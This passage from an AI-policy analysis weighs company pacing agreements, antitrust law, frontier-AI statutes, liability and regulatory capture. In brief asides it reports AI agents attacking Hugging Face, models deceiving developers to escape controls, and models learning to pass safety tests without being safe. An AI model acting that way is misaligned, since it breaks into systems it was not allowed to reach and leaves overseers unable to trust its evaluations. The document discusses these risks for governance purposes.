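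Nobody has measured the real rate. It is fixed in the basic model, but in an extension companies can raise it by investing more in safety, with diminishing returns. A delay would then achieve more if companies also moved people and computing power to safety research, as Anthropic says it is doing with its staff.

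## Why an agreement among companies leaves the core problem unsolved

An agreement among companies can slow down the companies that join it. The core problem is to keep everyone, including people who never signed anything, from building a superintelligence that humans cannot control, for as long as anyone is able to build one. The argument that company agreements leave this problem unsolved has six premises:

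1. Some capable developers will not join.
2. The number of developers able to build dangerous systems grows.
3. The gain from defection rises as superintelligence nears.
4. Companies cannot bind their successors, owners or governments.
5. Companies lack the authority to decide how far machines may exceed people.
6. The danger lasts longer than such agreements can.

Amodei accepts at least part of the conclusion. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which Mowshowitz thought conclusive. The dispute is about how much of the problem remains once companies agree. That depends heavily on how long the agreement has to last, since one lasting two years faces far fewer difficulties than one lasting fifty.

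### Some capable developers will not join

A company agreement could safely ignore developers who were many years behind, but the main groups of outsiders are only months behind.

The leading American AI company can change within weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single index of capability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 overtook it 16 days later. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Google kept releasing models during the autumn's calls for restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, counts four releases in the Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. Google's rivals can see that they might fall behind if they paused, although these releases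 don't prove that Google is training at full speed.

Estimates of how far the leading companies are ahead of Chinese developers and of open-weight models, which anyone can download, depend on the method. Epoch AI counts the months since the leading models first reached a given model's score. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the Chinese lag because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models on its own hacking tasks.

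| Lead | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| American companies over one another | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei, cited by Freedom Bunker |
| American over Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei, cited by Freedom Bunker |
| American over Chinese models | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| American over Chinese models, counting unreleased ones | About 9 months | ChinaTalk |
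| Closed over open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Closed over open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months in mid-2026 | AISI |
| Closed over open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 7 months in October 2026 | Epoch AI |

All of these figures are rough. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by four months and by 8 index points, but at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

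The trend is also unclear. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the best Chinese model was only 3 per cent behind on one benchmark, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. But a small gap in scores can represent many months of work, especially when scores are near the maximum. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) sees the Chinese lag growing to as much as nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and companies resist distillation.

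By these estimates, a careful group of companies would not have several years before competitors caught up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even if the United States and China paused together, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere.

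These estimates could be too pessimistic if followers depend on the leaders. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. The laboratories train on the outputs of American models (a practice called distillation), buy training data after its price has fallen, and copy methods that others have already tested. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation reduces that lead by about half. If the leaders slowed down, the followers would have less to copy and would slow down too. ChinaTalk expects that limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

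This is a good reason to doubt that every slowdown lets China win. It is less reassuring about a complete halt, because followers could copy existing models until they caught up, then pull ahead at their own slower pace. ChinaTalk's conclusion also concerns American regulation, which would cover every developer in the country. A company agreement would leave out any American developer that refused to join, even one only weeks behind.

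### The number able to build dangerous systems grows

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less training compute each year. Suppose a dangerous system costs 10 billion dollars to train today, and the price of computing stays the same. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, training the same system will cost about 41 million dollars after five years. If it falls sixfold a year, training will cost about 1.3 million dollars.

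| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $5 billion | $1.25 billion | $313 million |
| Threefold | $3.3 billion | $370 million | $41 million |
| Sixfold | $1.7 billion | $46 million | $1.3 million |
| Sixtyfold | $167 million | $46,000 | $13 |

Published estimates span this whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly two- to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which the compute needed falls roughly three- to fourfold a year, halving every six to eight months. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

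The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It follows only the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, and finds that the compute required halves every two months. Extending that rate for five years gives an implausibly low price of 13 dollars, so the rate is unreliable over that long a period.

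*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its own estimate more directly, by looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. But developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so researchers must estimate that too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the error bars on such estimates "almost comically wide".

Still, even at the slowest rate in the table, the cost falls from a sum that only the largest companies and states could pay to one that many more could raise. Cheaper chips would lower it further. Running a model is also becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of test performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms account for about threefold. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier's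 performance within about a year.

Past savings in compute may not continue, however, if developers stop building ever larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the estimated gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more compute at larger scales, so as budgets grew about fourfold a year, their effect could look like a steady flow of new ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the measured gains would have been much smaller without growing budgets. A newcomer training a small model would also benefit less, so the table may overstate how cheap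 dangerous systems will become.

Restricting research would further slow the fall in cost. If restrictions halved the rate of improvement, so that a threefold saving took two years instead of one, the system in the example would still cost about 640 million dollars after five years. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs.

Companies that sign an agreement could limit their own research and stop publishing their methods. This could make a considerable difference, because they can afford the largest experiments. But they couldn't stop universities or state laboratories from working on the same problems, or withdraw methods and models that are already public. More developers will therefore probably become able to build a given dangerous system, though nobody can predict to within several years when that will happen.

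Governments face this problem too. *The Closing Window* argues that controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### The gain from defection rises as superintelligence nears

A company that secretly breaks an agreement gains a head start, which becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, three months of secret work would bring as much progress as six months did before. Full recursive self-improvement could make such a lead permanent, and in the payoff models an agreement fails once a permanent lead is likely enough.

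The commercial stakes are already high. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was claiming a potential market of 30 trillion dollars before going public. This number is a sales pitch, but investors who believed it would not easily forgive the company for losing its lead. Governments face similar pressure. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that Sacks has said "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China.

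However, the danger to the defector also rises. As in the assurance game, a company that understood this might have more reason to keep an agreement near the end than at the beginning. The premise therefore can't be true of every developer. It applies mainly to those who underestimate the danger or expect to control a system that others could not.

The agreement may fail if even one developer wrongly concludes that its own system is safe enough to go ahead. Suppose each developer has a 10 per cent chance of making this mistake. If five developers judge independently, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With twenty developers, it is 88 per cent. Sharing evidence would make their judgments less independent and, ideally, more accurate.

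A leader's sincere promise to stop, such as Amodei's, doesn't remove this risk. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Anthropic would find out in time that it could not build AI safely.

### Companies cannot bind their successors, owners or governments

The people who control a company change. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and within weeks its shares had dipped below their offer price of 83 dollars, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic's trial waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes this difference to pressure from investors to keep releasing models. That is an interpretation, but new owners do give a company new reasons to reconsider its earlier promises.

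Staff can also leave and start a new company that the agreement doesn't cover. OpenAI published its charter in 2018, and within three years Amodei and several colleagues had left to found Anthropic, which the charter did not bind.

Companies have even less power over governments. A state can set up its own laboratory, buy AI for its armed forces or take control of a developer, whatever that developer has promised its competitors.

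Companies can bind themselves to some extent. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Competitors could also sign a contract and each deposit a large sum with a third party, which a company would forfeit if it broke the contract. The deposit would still deter a new chief executive who had never agreed with the promise.

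These devices could make an agreement last longer, but each has a weakness. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose. The parties to a contract can agree to cancel it, and a court may refuse to enforce one in which competitors limit their output. A deposit that a company can afford may be small compared with the value of reaching superintelligence first.

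Voluntary inspection has a similar weakness. Karpf argues that supervisors can work inside banks only because governments require banks to admit them. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Karpf also expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. Government inspectors would face the same temptation, but the company could not make them leave.

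### Companies lack the authority to decide how far machines may exceed people

A decision about how far to let superintelligence exceed human abilities would affect everyone, including people who never use AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims the right to make it alone. Altman and Amodei both think society must have a say.

Companies need no special authority to hold back. A company that builds a less powerful system than it could is using its ordinary freedom and imposes no new danger on anyone. But if the members of an agreement can raise the limit on how powerful their systems may be, they can also expose people who had no part in the decision to a more dangerous system.

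Critics also object that governments may be no wiser than companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, considers the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. In remarks carried by Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes politicians who expect engineers to solve the problem and engineers who expect regulation to solve it. An American government would also decide for billions of people who can't vote in its elections.

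These are good reasons to limit what any government can do alone, but not to give its authority to companies. Voters can remove a government, courts can overrule an agency, and other states can negotiate with it. People outside an AI company have few comparable ways to change its decisions, and companies can use their influence to keep it that way. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote in a post carried by Common Dreams that Anthropic's lobbying looked like that of a company seeking as little democratically accountable oversight as possible.

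Even if every developer joined an agreement and kept it, there would still be a case for making this decision publicly. That case is about who has the right to decide, so it does not show that a company agreement would fail to prevent a catastrophe.

### The danger lasts longer than such agreements can

If an agreement has the same chance r of breaking down every year, its chance of lasting T years is

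(1 − r)ᵀ

| Chance of breakdown each year | Chance of lasting 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 96% | 82% | 36% |
| 0.2% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

An agreement between AI companies with a 2 per cent risk of breaking down each year would have only about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. Even that yearly risk would be impressively low for a promise between competitors; Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. For about a 90 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, the companies would have to cut the yearly risk to 0.2 per cent, or one breakdown in 500 years on average. The same arithmetic applies to laws and treaties, so they must be much more reliable than a typical company promise, as well as binding.

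Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. Even then, somebody might build it unsafely. People would still know how to build a dangerous system, so some form of control might have to continue for as long as people have computers.

The assumption of a constant yearly risk is too simple, because an agreement that survives its early years may become more reliable as its members set up inspection bodies and learn to trust one another. Members can also repair an agreement after it breaks down. If only one breakdown in ten has irreversible consequences, a 2 per cent yearly chance of breakdown means a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of irreversible failure. The chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 50 years is then about 90 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if every breakdown were irreversible.

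The danger of a lapse therefore depends on how much a developer can do before the others restore the agreement. The others have time to respond if a dangerous system takes years and billions of dollars to build, but even a brief lapse could be long enough to build one that takes a few weeks and little money. Falling training costs and faster AI research both make lapses more dangerous, so an agreement would have to become more reliable over time to keep the risk constant.

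### The view that only a short transition needs managing

The most serious objection to this argument is that the dangerous period may be short. On this view, the danger is greatest when AI is very powerful but people don't yet know how to make it reliably safe. Once they have safe advanced AI, it could help them govern later systems by speeding up safety research, repairing software flaws, looking for signs of deception in other models and helping inspectors find secret projects. Companies would then need to keep their agreement for a few years at most. Even with a 10 per cent chance of breaking down each year, an agreement would have an 81 per cent chance of lasting two years.

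Amodei comes close to this view. He calls the present the "most treacherous stretch" and expects well-directed AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that an extra year or two could help a lot.

The case for this view is stronger than it may sound. If making advanced AI safe would take human researchers 20 years, and AI made their work ten times faster, they would need only two. Companies might also accept two years of restraint when they would never accept fifty. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of a long halt could mean many deaths from diseases that AI would have cured.

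But this view assumes that AI will speed up safety research enough. If AI only doubled the pace of research, the same 20 years of work would still take ten. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, even with help from AI. Nobody has measured how much safety work remains, so neither Lifland nor Amodei can settle the question with existing evidence.

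Developers must also actually gain the time they need. AI Futures has modelled how far different measures would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. These are Lifland's median estimates:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
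| 14-day wait, as in Anthropic's trial | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates are highly uncertain and assume that developers keep applying the waits as AI research accelerates. In the model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training adds only two or three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion about the 14-day wait with a simpler calculation. If six generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a decisive level of capability, six waits would add only 84 days. Gaining Amodei's extra year or two would therefore require much stronger measures, and most current leads over outsiders are shorter than that.

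People must also be able to tell whether the AI they rely on is safe. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's concern that powerful models may evade assessments. A model that had learned to pass safety tests without being safe could help supervise its successors. Requiring independently built systems to check one another might help, but only if they did not share the same faults.

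Defences must also reach the people who need them, so defenders can find a flaw first and still be too late to protect everyone. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly 1,000 dollars each. Firefox's developers had already published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

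Someone must have the right to use safe AI to stop reckless developers, because an AI that only gives advice can't stop a developer who ignores it. Companies that used AI to shut down other people's projects would be exercising an authority nobody gave them, and governments that did so would need rules that last beyond the transition. A short-term agreement among companies might therefore be enough to reach safe AI, but governing the systems that follow would require other arrangements too.

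### Which premises carry the argument

The main problem is that an agreement among companies doesn't bind developers who don't join, and a growing number of developers could build dangerous systems. The leading developers are months ahead of others, and the cost of reaching a given level of capability has been falling quickly, although nobody knows how long that will continue. Even if every member kept the agreement, some developers outside it could therefore still cause a catastrophe. Companies also can't bind governments, which widens the gap because states can develop these systems themselves.

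The premise that the gain from defection rises is less certain, because the danger to a defector rises as well. The argument does not depend on this premise. The premise about authority is a separate reason for public decisions, and it would apply even if the companies' agreement worked perfectly.

How much a company agreement can achieve depends on how long the danger lasts. An agreement might cover most of the transition if researchers can make advanced AI safe within a year or two and outsiders stay behind for that long. If researchers need a decade, the leads in the table are far too short, and falling costs will probably have brought in more developers who never joined the agreement.

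## What national governments can add

National governments can permit rival AI companies to agree on a slower pace, turn the companies' promises into legal duties, or forbid the most dangerous work. By December 2026, governments had mostly imposed mild legal duties. The main laws on frontier AI require developers to disclose their safety practices, but leave them largely free to train a powerful model and use it internally.

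### Why an agreement on pace is legally risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, outlaws agreements "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department can prosecute violations, which carry fines of up to $100 million for companies and up to ten years in prison for individuals. Customers can also sue for three times their losses.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves. Competitors who fix prices, divide up customers or jointly cut output generally lose, whatever their reasons, once the other side proves they agreed to do so. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must show harm to competition, and the defendants can then point to benefits such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have produced the same benefits.

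A court could treat a joint slowdown as a cut in output, or as a safety standard to be judged by its effects. Even under the second, more lenient test, safety is an uncertain defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so defendants could not argue that competition itself was harmful. AI developers could argue that testing makes their products better, a benefit courts recognise. That argument applies less easily to protecting people who never buy the product.

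In 1969 the US Justice Department challenged an agreement about the pace of innovation, accusing the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. Their alleged agreement held back a safety improvement, whereas Amodei wants to hold back a dangerous product, but in both cases rivals would be deciding together how fast a technology should advance.

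Sharing information about threats is much safer legally. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges about cyberattacks were unlikely to cause problems under competition law, which both agencies enforce. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, this policy covers technical material, such as an attack's signature, but not prices, output or business plans. AI developers could probably exchange reports of incidents and flaws in their models on similar terms. Release dates, spending on training and the pace of development are much closer to what competitors normally have to decide separately.

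### The lawsuit of 18 September

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI company and Google in a federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when the heads of the other three companies publicly endorsed the essay by Anthropic's Amodei. They say the coordination began with the employees' letter in July. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less than it would have been under competition.

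The subscribers accept that a company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American courts generally protect such requests, even from rivals who hope the resulting law will reduce competition. The companies can therefore campaign together for a mandatory slowdown with much less legal risk than if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

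At the time of filing, no judge had ruled on the claims or allowed the four subscribers to represent anyone else. The Supreme Court requires plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, beyond similar behaviour, and publicly endorsing an essay is not obviously a promise to do anything. The subscribers must also show that they lost something, which is harder because Google, for one, kept releasing models throughout the autumn. Detailed terms would make a pacing agreement easier to verify but also easier to challenge in court, because the text would prove that the companies had agreed.

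### Permission without an exemption

Current and former officials from both parties doubt that AI companies need an exemption from competition law. According to Mondaq, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that has a concern.

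Developers can already ask the division for a business-review letter. They describe their plan, and the division states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. This process suits a narrow plan, such as a shared method for testing whether agents escape from a closed environment. But the division can change its mind, and the letter does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. A court may still find the letter's reasoning persuasive. Even if the four developers had obtained such a letter before 12 September, the subscribers could still have sued.

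Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, offers stronger protection. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that keep to the approved terms a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Nobody has established that a slowdown in AI would qualify. The president would also have to support a slowdown, and Trump does not. Even if he approved an agreement, this would not protect the companies from competition authorities in Europe or elsewhere.

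The legal risk therefore depends on how companies arrange a pause. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause the relevant work if a model fails. The developer of that model would notify other developers, who would pause similar work until safeguards were ready. The paper describes four versions of this scheme, and the table adds an assessment of each version's legal risk under American law.

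| Version | How a pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, if the decisions are truly separate |
| Pausing agreement | Developers agree in advance to pause under set conditions | High |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every member's models, and all members agree to pause if one fails | High, though rivals exchange fewer secrets |
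| Legal requirement | The law requires developers to run the tests and pause | Low, because developers are obeying the law |

A shared auditor can confirm that members comply without showing them one another's models. But rivals notified that a model has failed also learn that its developer has reached a new level of capability. A trailing company might respond by speeding up, unless it was already bound to pause. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but saw competition law as a major obstacle. A legal requirement largely removes that obstacle and also covers developers that would never have agreed to pause.

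### What a legal duty changes

A legal duty applies to a company whether or not its leaders accept the reasons for it. Casar, who co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

Governments can also compel companies to hand over information. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an FTC investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to produce internal documents. A voluntary evaluator such as METR cannot question a chief executive under oath. The FTC's power over deception also gives voluntary promises some legal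 weight. The agency cannot enforce a safety pledge as such, but it can act against a company that misleads customers about its safety practices.

Laws written specifically for frontier AI go further. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar terms to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

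| Question | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those whose models used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training | Those that train with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million | Much as in California |
| Training | Developers must notify the Commission when they know a model will pass the threshold | No approval or limit | No approval or limit |
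| Internal use | Largely outside the Act if the model never reaches the market | Developers must send the state summaries of their risk assessments | Much as in California |
| Release | Developers must test models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report incidents | Developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Much as in California |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
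| Power to stop a model | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None | None |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in early 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation. He writes that Anthropic supported all three because, in earlier years, nobody knew enough about the risks to write more specific rules, but he thinks transparency is no longer enough.

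Transparency laws still leave large gaps, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI's agents injured nobody. The attack might still qualify under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute. A clearer law would require developers to report any unauthorised entry into an outside system, whether or not anybody was hurt.

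The fines also differ greatly in their power to deter. California's largest fine for one violation, a million dollars, would hardly affect the decisions of a company with revenue of 50 billion dollars a year, which takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. A fine of three per cent of its turnover would be 1.5 billion dollars, or about 11 days of revenue. A company that expected to gain a permanent lead might think even that worth paying, so a regulator also needs the power to stop a model.

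The European Union has that power, but its law is weakest at the stage where recursive self-improvement would begin, because the AI Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. A company could spend months using a powerful model to build its successor without selling access to the model. California does require large developers to consider and report on the dangers of internal use, but the state cannot order them to stop.

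### Who could halt a model, and under what rules

The United States government has already interrupted access to frontier models, though not under a law written for that purpose. According to a partisan account, Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), the Commerce Department issued a national-security directive on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and received no specific reasons.

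The episode suggests that Washington can act within hours when it wants to. It also shows why a statute should specify who may halt a model, on what evidence and for how long. A company that cannot learn the reasons for an order cannot correct the fault or show that there was none. The same month, Trump signed an executive order that lets developers share models with the government before release, a process that ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes as voluntary.

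Before the midterms, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge its decision in federal court. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by one Democratic and one Republican member of the House, would let the secretary of homeland security order companies to slow down, suspend or shut down AI products. Blocking release would do little about a dangerous model that a company was already using internally. The secretary could order the company to shut down such a model under the House bill, but only if officials knew it existed.

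In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He would let the government block a model for only four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism.

Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fears that such limits would not last. Freedom Bunker quotes him predicting that regulators would demand changes to models in the name of fighting disinformation, leading to a "surveillance and censorship state". A narrow list of dangers and a right of appeal would make this harder but not impossible. An emergency directive offers a company less protection than either and seems at least as easy to misuse.

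### Regulatory capture

Sacks's best-known objection is that Anthropic wants regulation because it would hurt competitors. In October 2025, he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. In September, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down without asking anyone's permission, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that the two companies form a duopoly at the frontier, so nobody could stop them from setting a slower pace.

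This is a fair challenge to a company that describes its models as dangerous. But if the two companies slowed down together, they would be making the kind of arrangement the subscribers are suing over. If each decided separately, it would face the choice described earlier between holding back alone and racing. Sacks's claim that market pressure already rewards reliable models helps his case more, because that pressure would give each company a reason to be careful whatever the others do.

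The economic argument that regulation leads to capture rests on fixed costs. An audit that costs 10 million dollars a year takes 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns 50 billion, but 20 per cent of the revenue of one that earns 50 million. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds could protect start-ups. California's revenue threshold does this, but it is less help to a challenger that has just crossed it or to a developer of open-weight models. According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), Meta is the most exposed competitor because of its open models. Meta can easily afford an audit, but it would have difficulty with a rule that assumes a developer can withdraw a faulty model, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

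The same column cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. This is a good warning about economic regulation in particular. The board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and at what fares, so established airlines had a strong reason to influence it. A different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, certified that aircraft were safe. An AI regulator would be less useful to incumbents if it could judge only the safety of a model and had no say in whether the market needed another developer.

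Sacks also objects to delay. In August he dismissed plans for an industry-run testing body under government supervision as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicted that models would wait for years, as new drugs do, and that China would win. Pacing is meant to cause some delay, but a queue holds up safe models along with dangerous ones. One solution is a deadline, as in American merger law. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days, after which they can proceed unless officials ask for more information or go to court. Legislators would have to decide whether a company can release an AI model if the agency misses its deadline. Allowing release would let dangerous models through when the agency is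 understaffed, but forbidding it would let the agency stop a company by doing nothing.

Finally, Sacks claims that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" and so not independent. A voluntary system leaves evaluators open to this charge, whether or not it is true. A government could instead assign evaluators to companies and pay the evaluators from a levy on the whole industry, which would give them less reason to please any one developer.

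Companies also try to shape the rules before there is a regulator to capture. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reports that Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's Brockman, spent more than a million dollars opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to a group on the other side. The donations show that AI companies disagree about regulation, which makes it less likely that one of them will write the rules alone. They also show how much companies can spend for or against the lawmakers who write those rules.

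### Liability as an alternative

Sacks and the Townhall columnist would rely more on liability, which has two advantages over approval in advance. Companies pay more when their products do more damage, so a small company with a harmless product pays little. Officials also don't have to predict which models will be dangerous. According to Baker Botts, the administration's Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

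Liability works badly for very large harms because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth 1 trillion dollars takes a 1 per cent risk of causing 10 trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 100 billion dollars, but the company's expected loss is at most 10 billion. If removing the risk cost 30 billion, society would benefit, but a company that cared only about profit would refuse to pay. After a loss of control over a superintelligence, there might also be no courts to enforce liability.

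Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. The developer would then pay before a catastrophe that could leave it unable to. A court hearing a claim over the Hugging Face attack would consider what the swarm might have done, as well as the minimal economic damage. However, judges and juries would have to estimate that risk, and their estimates would be as uncertain as a regulator's before release.

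A country can use both regulation and liability, but the details of one affect the other. In 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims against its manufacturer. If Congress created an approval process for AI without addressing liability, developers might argue that approval of a model similarly protected them. This is a good reason for Amodei's proposal to keep companies liable even if they comply with the rules.

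### The Sanders–Casar ban

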